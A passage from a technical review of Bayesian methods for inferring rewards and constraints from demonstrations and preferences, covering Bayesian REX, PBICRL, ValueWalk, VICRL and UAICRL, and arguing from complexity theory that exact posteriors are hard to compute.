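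*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) used this likelihood to infer rewards in Atari video games. Its algorithm, Bayesian REX, trains a neural network to compress each screen into 64 features and then freezes it, so that the reward is a weighted sum of the features. The algorithm adds up the features along each run once and stores the totals, so scoring a new set of weights takes one multiplication per feature per run. With 12 demonstrations, which make 66 ranked pairs, it drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop. Ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would have needed over ten hours on a graphics processor for a single sample.

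The samples were also useful. In the game Beam Rider, a policy that does nothing had a mean predicted return of 102.5, well above the 57.6 of the best of four trained policies, although its true score was zero. Its 5th percentile, however, was −1,557, while those of the trained policies were all positive. A single reward function would have given no such warning. (The posterior covers only the final weights, so it leaves out any doubt about the features themselves.)

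Bayesian REX depends on runs of different quality. On small grid worlds with more than five optimal demonstrations and no rankings provided, it did significantly worse than ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, even though it generated rankings by placing random runs below the expert's. When both methods received ranked, suboptimal runs, Bayesian REX did better. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) continues this line of work.

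### PBICRL and its margins

Dimitris Papadimitriou and Daniel Brown, two of the three people behind BICRL, applied the idea to constraints in their 2024 paper *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*. They call the method Preference-Based Bayesian Inverse Constraint Reinforcement Learning (PBICRL). A hypothesis gives each feature j an indicator c_j, which is 1 if the feature is a constraint, and a penalty weight w_j. With known nominal weights n_j, the reward in state s is

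r(s) = sum over j of (n_j + c_j w_j) φ_j(s)

where φ_j(s) is the value of feature j in that state. One feature might be 1 inside a certain region and 0 elsewhere, for instance.

The person sorts the runs into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and PBICRL treats every run in a better group as preferred to every run in a worse one. For ξ in group k and ζ in a worse group l,

P(ξ ≻ ζ) = exp(β r̄(ξ) − m_kl) / [exp(β r̄(ξ) − m_kl) + exp(β r̄(ζ))]

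Here r̄ is the average reward per step, which makes runs of different lengths comparable, and m_kl is the margin by which group k should be better than group l. The likelihood is the product over all such pairs.

At each iteration, the sampler picks a feature at random and either flips its indicator or adds Gaussian noise to its weight. It then accepts or rejects the change by the usual rule, using the ratio of the two likelihoods.

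The margin is needed because, without it, the probability of a preference soon hardly changes as the difference between the runs grows. With β = 1 and no margin, a hypothesis that puts the better run 5 units ahead gives the preference a probability of 0.993, and one that puts it 10 units ahead gives 0.99995, so the data hardly favour either hypothesis. With a margin of 6, the probabilities are 0.27 and 0.98, so the data strongly favour the larger gap.

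Margins also help with the basic ambiguity of constraint inference. In the three-route example, suppose that a forbidden cell carries a penalty of 5 and, for simplicity, that routes are compared by total return. A preference for route B over route A has a probability of 0.27 if cell a is free and 0.98 if it is forbidden, so it multiplies the odds that a is forbidden by about 3.7. A preference for B over C multiplies the odds for cell c by only 1.13, the same as one demonstration of B, because C's low return already explains it. But if the person also says that C is much worse than B, expressed as a margin of 4, the factor rises to 8, because C's lower nominal return does not explain so large a difference.

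The likelihood treats the pairs as independent evidence, although each run appears in many of them. Three good runs along B and three bad runs along C make nine pairs, which raise the probability that c is forbidden from 0.50 to 0.76. Three separate comparisons would raise it only to 0.59. In the experiments, 200 sorted runs make 10,000 pairs, so the resulting posterior would be far too narrow.

The other problem is that the acceptance rule contains no prior. When an indicator is 0, its weight has no effect on the likelihood, so the sampler accepts every change to it and the weight can drift anywhere. Unless the weights are bounded, the total probability is infinite and the share of samples with c_j = 1 has no clear meaning. Adding a prior on the weights could fix this. The problem matters less for Papadimitriou and Brown, who report only the MAP estimate.

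### Point-mass and Fetch-Reach results

The point-mass environment is a plane with a goal and two regions to avoid, an orange one with a penalty of 10 and a red one with a penalty of 100. The known nominal reward has two further features, the inverse distance to the goal and a penalty for each step. Papadimitriou and Brown sorted 60 runs into each of three groups and compared PBICRL with Bayesian preference learning, a version of Bayesian REX that lacks the indicators. Without margins, PBICRL identified the two constraints correctly, whereas the baseline also penalized features that should have had no penalty. The indicators therefore help, since they let the sampler set a penalty to exactly zero in one move.

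The inferred red penalty was too small until they tuned the margins. They assumed that a person had judged the gap between bad and very bad runs to be about four times the gap between good and bad ones. They then ran the whole inference with several sets of margins and kept the set that best reproduced this ratio, which significantly improved the inferred weights.

The Fetch-Reach environment has a simulated robot arm and two rectangular regions with penalties of 20 and 100. The person judged the two gaps in this environment to be about equal. In both environments, the estimates improved as the number of runs per group rose from 20 to 100.

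The assumed judgements were very accurate. The 4 to 1 ratio matches the average rewards computed with the true penalties, and the runs came from trained policies rather than people. A real person might say 2 to 1 or 10 to 1, which would change the red penalty. The tuning also multiplies the computation by the number of candidate margin sets, but each run of the inference is short enough to make this practical.

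### The comparison with ICL

The most striking results come from HalfCheetah and Ant, two simulated walking robots. Each robot incurs a penalty when its forward position z passes a boundary, at 8 for HalfCheetah and 10 for Ant. PBICRL must infer both the boundary and the penalty. Papadimitriou and Brown compare it with Inverse Constraint Learning (ICL), which returns a point estimate. ICL alternates between training a policy under the current constraint and raising the cost of that policy's behavior while keeping the expert's average cost below a bound.

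| | PBICRL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Squared location error, HalfCheetah | 0.073 | 69.74 |
| Squared location error, Ant | 0.20 | 103.37 |
| Runtime, HalfCheetah | 3,298 s | 20,650 s |
| Runtime, Ant | 3,165 s | 22,703 s |

The paper describes the saving in time as "an order of magnitude", but the ratios are 6.3 and 7.2.

The square roots of ICL's errors are about 8.4 and 10.2, so ICL put the boundary roughly where the robots start. It failed completely to find the constraint, which is somewhat suspicious because ICL had worked on these robots before. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) introduced ICL and reported errors of 0.05 on HalfCheetah and 0.07 on Ant. These figures aren't directly comparable, because they measure the difference between two functions with values from 0 to 1, averaged over positions from −5 to 5, and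 the constraint stopped the robot from going below −1. But if the learned function had a sharp edge, an error of 0.05 over a range of 10 would put that edge about half a unit from the true boundary.

The two methods also received different information. PBICRL had 100 good runs and 100 runs labelled as bad. ICL had 200 runs that all counted as good, although some violated the constraint. Gaurav and colleagues designed ICL for data that satisfy the constraint on average, and they expect it to learn a different constraint if the demonstrations are suboptimal.

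PBICRL was also given the form of the constraint, a single threshold on z, while ICL normally fits a neural network. With labelled runs on both sides of a threshold, the task is close to one-dimensional classification. A far simpler method would probably do well too. It could place the boundary between the furthest point reached by any good run and the furthest point reached by the bad run that went least far. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of labelled violations than for the value of PBICRL's inference.

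The runtimes are more convincing. ICL's 6.3 hours on Ant is close to the 6 hours 25 minutes measured by Gaurav and colleagues, who used five rounds of policy training on each robot. If the comparison also used five, each round, or forward solve, took ICL about 4,100 seconds on HalfCheetah and 4,500 on Ant, and PBICRL finished its whole chain in less time than that. A BICRL-type sampler that ran a solve of that length for each of 10,000 samples would take more than 10,000 times as long as PBICRL.

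PBICRL can still go badly wrong when it has little data. With 20 runs per group, its squared error on HalfCheetah averaged 50.68 over five random seeds, with a standard deviation of 98.68. This would happen if four seeds came close and one missed the boundary by about 16. With 50 runs per group, the error fell to 0.13. A good posterior might have been visibly wide for such a failed seed, which would have warned the user. Papadimitriou and Brown note that the posterior could support active learning and safer policies, but they leave both to future work. Their results show that preferences give an accurate point estimate with little computation, but the quality of the posterior's uncertainty remains untested.

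The main drawback of this approach is that it needs data from runs that break the rules, which someone has to produce and label. This is easy in a simulator, but few people would want to collect a hundred such runs with a real car.

### ValueWalk: from values back to rewards

A learner that has only ordinary demonstrations can avoid planning by changing what it samples. PolicyWalk proposes rewards, plans to get the optimal values Q, and uses these to score the expert's actions. ValueWalk, which Bajgar and colleagues introduced in 2024, proposes the values directly and computes the rewards from them:

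R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × expected value of [max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. If an action has a value of 3, the best action in the next state has a value of 5 and γ is 0.9, the reward must be 3 − 4.5 = −1.5. Finding rewards from values takes only one pass, because every value is already known. Finding values from rewards takes many sweeps, because each value depends on later values that are also unknown. On a 10 by 10 grid with four actions, one pass takes 400 updates, while a solve with 100 sweeps takes 40,000.

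The likelihood is computed from the values and the prior from the rewards. The prior density also needs a correction, because equal steps in value space don't correspond to equal steps in reward space. The rewards are R = (I − γP)Q, where P contains the probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next under the best policy for Q, and the correction is the determinant of I − γP. For 400 pairs, a standard method needs about 20 million multiplications to compute this determinant, far more than the pass itself needs. But the determinant changes only when the best policy changes, and Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving it out made little difference to the samples.

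The calculation is differentiable, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. It needed 0.20 seconds per effective sample on the 3 by 3 grid, 0.71 on the 6 by 6 and 0.77 on the 12 by 12. On the largest grid, that is about 320 times as fast as PolicyWalk, so a thousand effective samples take about 13 minutes instead of nearly three days. The better sampler accounts for a factor of about 13 and the change of variable for a further factor of 24. On the smallest grid, statistical tests found no significant difference between the posteriors from ValueWalk and PolicyWalk.

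ValueWalk also works with continuous states, where it samples the weights of a small neural network for Q. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on three standard control tasks: balancing a pole, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a simulated spacecraft. Training took between 2 and 19 hours, even though the largest network had only two layers of 24 units.

### How ValueWalk compares with AVRIL

AVRIL, which Alex Chan and Mihaela van der Schaar published in 2021, took one to five minutes on the same tasks. It is a variational method, so it fits a simple distribution to the posterior instead of sampling from it. One network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward in each state, a second network estimates Q, and a penalty in the training objective keeps the reward and Q estimates roughly consistent with the equation above.

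AVRIL also avoids repeated planning, but it keeps a single estimate of Q. The rewards have to agree with that estimate, which makes their distribution much too narrow. On the 3 by 3 grid, the true rewards of the goal and the unsafe cell were both extremely unlikely under AVRIL's posterior. The unsafe cell also looked no worse than most others, because the expert never visited it and AVRIL doesn't use the environment's dynamics. A version with access to the dynamics corrected this second error. The error is serious for constraint inference because the expert never visits the forbidden cells.

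On the control tasks, both methods came close to the expert with 15 demonstrations, but ValueWalk needed fewer. With very little data on the landing task, AVRIL gave the expert's actions in test runs an average log probability of about −10, or roughly 1 in 20,000, although only four actions were available. Its predictions also tended to become less certain as the data increased, whereas Bayesian updating normally makes them more certain. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise reports that the uncertainty estimates of a variational method were too unreliable for choosing new demonstrations.

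*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar et al., 2026) combines the two ideas by fitting a distribution over Q-values and deriving the rewards from it. Unlike AVRIL, the method keeps the uncertainty about Q, and it scales to learning Atari games from raw pixels.

### Does the trick work for binary constraints?

Bajgar and colleagues tested ValueWalk on rewards, and the rest of this argument is an inference from the algebra, not a published result. With a known nominal reward r, the same equation can be solved for the penalty:

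penalty(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × expected value of [max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)] − Q(s, a)

If every state-action pair may have its own penalty of any size, ValueWalk should carry over almost unchanged. In BICRL, however, a penalty is either 0 or λ. Suppose λ is 5 and the sampler raises one Q-value by 0.1. The penalty for that state-action pair changes from 5 to 4.9, or from 0 to −0.1, and BICRL permits neither result. Penalties in earlier states may change as well. The permitted constraint sets correspond to isolated points in the space of values, and a random step practically never lands on one. To jump from one such point to another, the sampler needs the values under the new constraint set, which take a forward solve to compute.

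Bajgar and colleagues state that the underlying condition is that the space of rewards and the space of values must have the same dimension. Shared parameters also violate this condition. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) describes a grid in which only the rewards of mud, water and lava are unknown. An arbitrary set of values would imply a different reward for each patch of mud. An obstacle described by two coordinates and a radius raises the same difficulty. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* used PolicyWalk for its structured environment and ValueWalk only where each state had its own random reward.

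A designer could relax the binary choice by allowing any penalty and using a prior with one peak at 0 and another at 5. Every step in value space would then be valid, but the sampler would have to cross the gap between the peaks to switch a cell between allowed and forbidden. If each peak is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, the prior density halfway between them is about 130,000 times lower than at either peak, and the chain would rarely cross. With a standard deviation of 1, the density is only 11 times lower and crossing is easy, but many samples would contain penalties of 2 or 3, which leave it unclear whether the cell is forbidden. The relaxation removes the forward solves, but the chain needs more steps as the prior gets closer to a true yes-or-no constraint.

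## What do variational and neural approximations save, and what do they lose?

Variational inference, which AVRIL uses for rewards, replaces the sampling chain with a search for the distribution in a simple family that is closest to the posterior. The search uses gradient steps, which suit neural networks, so the approach can handle problems with too many states to list individually, such as a simulated four-legged robot whose state has 113 dimensions.

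In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to constraints with a method they call Variational Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning (VICRL).

### A Beta distribution for every state-action pair

VICRL builds on the feasibility function of Anwar and colleagues, whose network outputs a value φ between 0 and 1 for each state-action pair. VICRL's network f outputs two numbers instead, and these set the parameters of a Beta distribution over φ:

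φ(s, a) ~ Beta(α, β), with [α, β] = log(1 + exp f(s, a))

The logarithm and exponential keep both parameters positive. (This β is unrelated to the expert's β.) The distribution's mean is α/(α + β), and for a given mean it gets narrower as α + β grows. For example, Beta(2, 8) and Beta(20, 80) both have a mean of 0.2, but their standard deviations are 0.12 and 0.04.

When both parameters of a Beta distribution are below 1, its density is highest near 0 and 1. This shape suits a hard constraint, where an action is either allowed or forbidden and the true φ is either 0 or 1. Beta(0.1, 0.1), for example, puts about four fifths of its probability below 0.1 or above 0.9. Beta(50, 50) puts almost all of its probability near 0.5, which describes an action that is half allowed.

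Training maximises a quantity known as the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

ELBO = E_q[log p(D | φ)] − KL(q(φ | D) ‖ p(φ))

Here D is the set of demonstrations, p(φ) is the prior and q is the distribution that the network describes. The first term is higher when constraints drawn from q explain the demonstrations well, and the second is a penalty that grows as q moves away from the prior. The ELBO plus the KL divergence from q to the posterior equals log p(D), which doesn't depend on q. Raising the ELBO therefore brings q closer to the posterior, even though we can't compute the posterior.

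The likelihood is the maximum-entropy formula, with the product of φ over a trajectory's steps in place of the yes-or-no test for forbidden moves. For the second term, Liu and colleagues use a sum over the state-action pairs in the data:

sum over (s, a) in D of KL(Beta(α, β) ‖ Beta(α₀, β₀))

where α₀ and β₀ are the prior's parameters. Each term has an exact formula:

KL = log B(α₀, β₀) − log B(α, β) + (α − α₀)[ψ(α) − ψ(α + β)] + (β − β₀)[ψ(β) − ψ(α + β)]

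B is the Beta function and ψ is the digamma function, and standard software provides both. With a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), the term is 0.79 for Beta(2, 8) and 1.81 for Beta(20, 80). It therefore penalises confidence as well as strict constraints, whereas the penalty of Anwar and colleagues depends only on their strictness.

### One training run instead of thousands

VICRL alternates between two steps, just as the point-estimate methods do:

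1. A reinforcement learning algorithm improves the current policy while limiting its cost, which is 1 − φ for each step.
2. The constraint network takes gradient steps that raise feasibility on the expert's state-action pairs and lower it on pairs from the policy's own runs, while the KL term pulls the Beta distributions towards the prior.

The policy carries over from one round to the next, so the whole procedure is one long training run. Liu and colleagues state that its computation is proportional to K × L × (M + N)/B, where K is the number of rounds, L is the maximum number of steps in a trajectory, M is the number of practice episodes, N is the number of sampled and expert trajectories, and B is the batch size. The same expression applies to the three point-estimate methods in their comparison. A run with one random seed took 2 to 4 hours on the simulated robots and 10 to 12 hours on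 a highway driving task.

The Beta distribution adds almost no computation. A network with 24 inputs and three hidden layers of 64 units, about the size used for the HalfCheetah robot, has roughly 9,800 weights, and the second output accounts for only 64 of them. On the simulated robots, VICRL is therefore 2,500 to 5,000 times as fast as the 417-day MCMC chain estimated earlier.

VICRL's saving relies on training only one policy, even though the first term of the ELBO averages over many possible constraint functions, each with its own normaliser and optimal policy. In the three-route example, suppose that c is free and that a has a 50% chance of being forbidden. Log Z is −1.65 if a is free and −2.87 if it is forbidden, so its average is −2.26. A learner that plans once, using a feasibility of 0.5 for a, gets −2.09 instead. Over ten demonstrations, this error makes the likelihood too low by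 a factor of nearly 6. The error disappears when the learner is sure about a, so it is largest when the posterior would be most useful.

### Two cells on one route

Approximating the posterior also loses information about how constraints depend on each other. Suppose corridor cells a1 and a2 from earlier both lie on route A, each with a 50% prior chance of being forbidden, and route C is known to be open. After many runs along route B, we can again infer that at least one cell is forbidden, but not which. The exact posterior gives 1/3 each to {a1}, {a2} and {a1, a2}, so each cell is forbidden with probability 2/3.

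Variational methods often treat such quantities as independent. VICRL does this too, because it draws φ separately for each state-action pair. The pairs share a network, which makes their α and β similar in similar states, but a low draw for a1 has no effect on the draw for a2. The table compares the exact posterior with two distributions that treat the cells as independent:

| Forbidden cells | Exact posterior | Independent, with 2/3 for each cell | Independent, with the smallest KL divergence |
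|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 1/9 | 0 |
| a1 only | 1/3 | 2/9 | 1/2 |
| a2 only | 1/3 | 2/9 | 0 |
| both | 1/3 | 4/9 | 1/2 |

The middle distribution has the right probability for each cell but gives 1/9 to the case where neither is forbidden, which the data rule out. Variational inference minimises KL(q ‖ p), the average of log(q/p) under the approximation q. This is infinite if q gives any probability to something impossible under p. If q treats the cells as independent, it can exclude the "neither" case only by giving one cell a probability of 1. The divergence is then log 3 minus the entropy of the other cell, so it is smallest when that cell has a probability of 1/2. Setting a1 to 1 and a2 to 1/2 gives the same divergence as setting a2 to 1 and a1 to 1/2, so the optimiser's starting values determine which cell q treats as certainly forbidden.

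After three runs along B, the best independent distribution gives both cells a probability of 0.73, slightly above the exact 0.66. From as early as the fifth run, the two probabilities differ. After ten runs, they are 0.998 and 0.51, although the exact value is 0.67 for both.

An agent that later has to cross a2 would therefore estimate the risk at either 1/2 or nearly 1, depending on the random seed. Running several seeds would expose the problem. If the expert then walks through a1 in another demonstration, a2 must be the forbidden cell. Refitting to all the data would give that answer, but using the old distribution as the prior would not, because it no longer contains the link between the two cells.

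The example uses yes-or-no constraints, and the effect is probably milder in VICRL, where feasibility is continuous. With a smooth network, it may also be easier to forbid two neighbouring cells than to give them different feasibility values. On 7 by 7 grid worlds, Liu and colleagues found that the recovered constraint sets were usually larger than the true ones, even where the policy matched the expert's well. The point-estimate methods had the same problem, though, so the likelihood's general tendency to add constraints is a more probable cause than the variational approximation.

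### More demonstrations, same width

An exact ELBO includes one KL term for the whole distribution, however many demonstrations there are. As demonstrations accumulate, the likelihood term grows relative to the KL term, and the posterior narrows. In VICRL's version, each state-action pair in the data adds its own KL term. Repeating the same demonstrations ten times therefore makes both terms ten times as large, so the best values of α and β stay the same and the posterior doesn't narrow.

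If the expert visits a single pair n times, the prior is uniform and the normaliser is ignored, Bayes' rule gives Beta(n + 1, 1), whose mean is 0.98 after 50 visits. The sum over pairs gives Beta(2, 1), with a mean of 0.67, whether there is one visit or 50. This follows from the published formula, not from an experiment, and an implementation could weight the KL term differently. But if the code follows the formula, the width of the Beta distribution is a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty, which should shrink as data arrive.

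The sum also omits pairs that are not in the data. In a remote cell that neither the expert nor the policy enters, an exact posterior would stay close to the prior. VICRL's network extrapolates there, and no term in the objective keeps its estimate near the prior.

### From a distribution to its mean

Even a good posterior helps little if the agent uses only its mean. Subramanian and colleagues point out that earlier Bayesian methods, including VICRL, return the mean constraint as a point estimate. The mean carries no measure of confidence, and they add that it is not sensitive to the number of demonstrations. An agent that uses only the mean treats Beta(2, 8) and Beta(20, 80) identically. It also can't distinguish an action that is either allowed or forbidden from one that is half allowed, because Beta(0.1, 0.1) and Beta(50, 50) both have a mean of 0.5.

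Liu and colleagues instead describe VICRL as requiring the agent to satisfy all the sampled constraints, and they credit this requirement for the agent's cautious policies. In their later survey, they also say that such methods typically sample constraints from the distribution.

The disagreement makes less difference than it seems to, because the VICRL paper's optimisation problem limits the expected cost, averaged over the randomness in the constraint. Suppose a trajectory crosses two cells, each with a mean feasibility of 0.8. If their feasibilities φ₁ and φ₂ are drawn independently, the expected value of the trajectory's cost, 1 − φ₁φ₂, is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, however wide the two distributions are. Sampling adds noise to training but leaves the average cost unchanged. The width would matter if the agent had to keep its cost low under each sampled constraint function separately.

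The uncertainty affects which mean the network learns. The likelihood contains the logarithm of φ for the pairs the expert visits, and for a given mean, the average logarithm is lower when the distribution is wider. Beta(9, 1) and Beta(0.9, 0.1) both have a mean of 0.9, but their average logarithms are −0.11 and −0.18, so the narrower distribution fits the expert's behaviour better. The distribution therefore acts partly as a regulariser, which could improve a policy, but the user still doesn't learn from it how far to trust a constraint. Subramanian and colleagues replace the mean with a quantile, at a confidence level the user chooses.

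We would also need evidence that the widths are calibrated before trusting them. If a method is well calibrated, about 70% of the cells to which it gives a 70% chance of being forbidden are in fact forbidden. Liu and colleagues evaluate VICRL by how often its policy violates the true constraint and how much reward it collects before doing so. Both are sensible measures of a policy, but a method could score well on them even if its widths were completely wrong.

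### Dropout and mutual information

Another way to represent uncertainty is to vary the network's weights. UAICRL, the method in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Liu, 2024), does this and handles two kinds of uncertainty separately. For randomness in the environment, it learns the distribution of future costs and limits the average over the worst outcomes, so the policy stays away from a forbidden area when a random slip could carry it inside. For epistemic uncertainty, it uses dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units. Each selection gives a slightly different constraint function, so M selections give M estimates of whether a trajectory is feasible.

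Xu and Liu measure epistemic uncertainty by the mutual information between the network's weights and the feasibility of a trajectory:

I = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is the entropy, which is 0 when a prediction is certain and 0.69 when it is fifty-fifty. If every dropout network predicts a feasibility of 0.5, the entropy of the average prediction and the average entropy of the individual predictions are both 0.69, so their difference, I, is 0. If half the networks predict 0.01 and the other half 0.99, the average prediction is still 0.5, but the individual entropies are only 0.06, so I is 0.64. I is large when the networks are individually confident but disagree, which suggests that more data would help.

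UAICRL subtracts a multiple of I from its training objective, which penalizes disagreement among its dropout networks on unfamiliar trajectories. Xu and Liu drop the first term of I because, they say, it doesn't depend on the individual weights, and they address that term by adding data instead. The remaining term rewards each network for having high entropy on unfamiliar trajectories, which means predicting a feasibility close to 0.5. This reduces I because networks that all predict 0.5 agree with each other, but their agreement doesn't come from more information about the constraint. A user who measured disagreement after training might therefore find little of it where data are scarce.

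The objective also averages over the demonstrations instead of summing over them, so repeating every demonstration ten times would not change it. The spread between dropout networks therefore depends on the dropout rate and on which situations the data cover, but not directly on the number of demonstrations.

### Generated trajectories

The added data come from a generator related to the generative flow network (GFlowNet). It assigns a flow to each action in each state, and training balances the flow into and out of every state, with a reward of 1 at the final states of recorded trajectories. The generator then picks actions with probabilities that depend on their flow, producing new trajectories that tend to end where recorded ones did. UAICRL trains one generator on the expert's trajectories and labels its output feasible, then trains a second on the current policy's trajectories and labels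 that output infeasible.

On a grid world, Xu and Liu show a generated trajectory that was missing from the expert's data. UAICRL also inferred fewer false constraints there than a point-estimate method. This is plausible, because varied expert-like routes make a method less likely to forbid everything the expert did not visit.

But counting a generated trajectory as a new observation of the expert increases the learner's confidence without additional evidence, much like using the same demonstrations twice. The labels can also be wrong, because the generator's reward depends only on where a trajectory ends, and routes A and B end at the same goal. If the expert's generator produced a run along route A, UAICRL would treat it as evidence that cell a is allowed.

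UAICRL keeps the single training loop. Training with one seed took 2 to 4 hours on the simulated robots and 3 to 5 hours on the highway task, although on different hardware from VICRL. Each additional dropout sample requires one more pass through the constraint network. For HalfCheetah, this network has 24 inputs and a single hidden layer of 20 units, so a pass takes about 500 multiplications.

To evaluate one state, the generator needs more than a million times as much computation as a dropout sample, though a graphics processor can do it quickly. It estimates the flow out of the state by sampling 10,000 actions and passing each through a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, which takes about 700 million multiplications. Estimating the flow into the state takes at least as many.

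Xu and Liu evaluate the method by violation rates, rewards and maps of the inferred constraints. None of these tests whether the dropout networks' predictions differ more where they are more often wrong. The mutual information affects the policy update only through the constraint function it helps to train.

### Degrees of belief from penalties

*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) infers soft constraints, which are finite penalties on states, actions or features. Its method, MESC-IRL, subtracts a weighted sum of features from the nominal reward and adjusts the weights to maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations. If the model's expert encounters a feature more often than the real expert does, the penalty on that feature rises.

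Each adjustment requires a forward solve to find how often the model's expert encounters each feature. This takes little computation on the 81-cell grids in the experiments. The method also works when actions sometimes fail, and it can transfer penalties on colours or actions to a new grid.

The result is one penalty for each feature, so it is a point estimate. Glazier and colleagues then convert the penalties into what they describe as a belief that a transition is forbidden:

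ζ = sigmoid((penalty − σ)/σ), with σ = √((σ_N² + σ_C²)/2)

where σ_N and σ_C are the standard deviations of the rewards with and without the nominal assumption of no constraints: σ_N refers to the nominal rewards and σ_C to the learned, constrained ones. A penalty equal to σ gives a ζ of 0.5, and one of 3σ gives 0.88. With no penalty at all, ζ is still 0.27, regardless of the number of demonstrations.

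The formula is useful in practice because it puts penalties from environments with different reward scales on a common scale. But ζ measures how large a penalty is, not how strongly the data support it. Suppose σ is 10. If a million demonstrations establish beyond doubt that the expert assigns a penalty of 5 to a certain shortcut, ζ is 0.38, while a penalty of 50 estimated from a handful of demonstrations gets a ζ of 0.98.

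ζ also depends on constraints elsewhere in the environment. If a tenth of all transitions carry a penalty of 50 and the other rewards vary little, σ is about 10.6 and each of these transitions has a ζ of 0.98. If half of them carry it, σ is about 17.7 and ζ falls to 0.86, even if the evidence about each transition is equally strong.

Maximum likelihood tends to add constraints where the expert never goes. This tendency also affects penalties, because their estimates in those places keep growing for as long as the optimiser runs, so ζ may depend on when training stopped.

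Liu et al. and Subramanian et al. both list an earlier paper by the same group among the works that learn a distribution over constraints. That description is too generous if it refers to the calculation above, which assumes a logistic distribution of fixed shape behind ζ and does not use Bayes' rule.

Glazier and colleagues evaluate their method mainly by its false positives and by how closely the predicted behaviour matches the demonstrations. With hard constraints, a threshold of 0.6 on ζ worked best overall. For soft constraints, they compare the learned ζ with a "true" ζ computed from the true penalties using the same formula. This tests whether the penalties are accurate, but not whether a ζ of 0.6 means a 60% chance. They leave out false negatives because demonstrations contain little information about cells that no sensible route would pass. That is reasonable when evaluating a point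 estimate, but a calibration test should include these cells because a posterior should represent the uncertainty about them.

Their experiments already provide most of what such a test needs. They place six constrained states at random on each grid, so the true constraints are known, and demonstrations are easy to generate. Someone could group the states by ζ and count how many in each group are constrained. The same test for VICRL or UAICRL on a simulated robot would need a new training run for each random constraint. A hundred runs of three hours each would take about 12 days on one machine, plus the time to train the experts.

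## Is there a limit to how cheaply the posterior can be computed?

To compute the posterior, every method so far needs many forward solves or many samples, or sacrifices accuracy. Complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no algorithm can avoid all three drawbacks on every problem, even if forward solves took no time. The relevant theorems are about logical formulas and graphs, not constraint inference. The translation into constraints below is derived from those theorems and is not a published result, but its steps are short enough to check by hand.

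### Every avoided route is a clause

Suppose an expert who never makes mistakes (the limit of large β) stands at a junction of many separate corridors. The floor of each corridor has tiles in one or more colours, and the same colour can occur in several corridors. A constraint forbids one colour in every corridor. The expert takes the corridor with the highest return among those with no forbidden colour. The learner knows the return of every corridor, so it knows which ones would have been better than the one the expert took.

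A constraint set fits this behaviour if it allows every colour in the corridor taken and forbids at least one colour in every better corridor. Worse corridors don't matter. As with the perfect experts of optimal control, the posterior is the prior restricted to the sets that fit.

For example, suppose the expert takes a grey corridor and passes up three better ones: one red and blue, one blue and green, and one green and yellow. There are 16 possible sets of forbidden colours, and eight are consistent with this choice. If each colour is independently forbidden with prior probability p = 1/2, these eight sets are equally probable. Blue is in six of them and red in five, so their posterior probabilities of being forbidden are 0.75 and 0.625.

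The smallest set that fits is a minimum hitting set, the smallest collection of colours that includes at least one from every better corridor. Richard Karp showed in 1972 that finding one is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give polynomial-time algorithms for thousands of other problems, which no one has found. The problem is still NP-hard when each corridor has only two colours, in which case it is the vertex cover problem. Finding the smallest set of constraints is also NP-hard, because we can turn any hitting-set problem into a junction with one corridor for each group of colours.

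If p is below 1/2, every extra constraint makes a set less probable, so the MAP estimate is the smallest set that fits, which is NP-hard to find. If p is above 1/2, the MAP estimate is trivial, since it forbids every colour the expert didn't walk on.

The posterior's normalising constant is the total prior probability of the sets that fit. In the example, these are the sets that satisfy

(red or blue) and (blue or green) and (green or yellow)

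where "red" stands for "red is forbidden". With p = 1/2, the constant is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^n for n colours, here 8/16. The formula is monotone, which means that it contains no negations. It is easy to satisfy, because forbidding all four colours always works, but the assignments are hard to count. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that counting them is #P-complete even with two variables per clause. This makes it as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Even the exact posterior probability of one fitting set would be enough to recover the count, because that probability is 2^−n divided by the normalising constant.

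### How much slower than polynomial?

NP-hardness doesn't establish how fast the computing time must grow. For that, researchers relied for about 25 years on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve 3SAT, the satisfiability problem with three variables per clause, grows exponentially with the number of variables. In late October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved it. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new algorithms count the satisfying assignments of a formula with n variables and a fixed number of variables per clause in time 2^O(n log log n/√(log n)).

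The formulas for avoided corridors are of this type, so with p = 1/2 the new algorithms would also compute the exact normalising constant in slightly less than exponential time. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists vertex cover among the other problems that would have subexponential algorithms.

None of this helps at realistic sizes. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), one of the bounds, as first published, beats trying every assignment only when the logarithm of the number of clauses exceeds 8,000. For that, the number of corridors would need to have more than 2,000 digits. The proofs were also new, and The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that the two computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis and one of its best-known sceptics were helping to organise an independent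 review.

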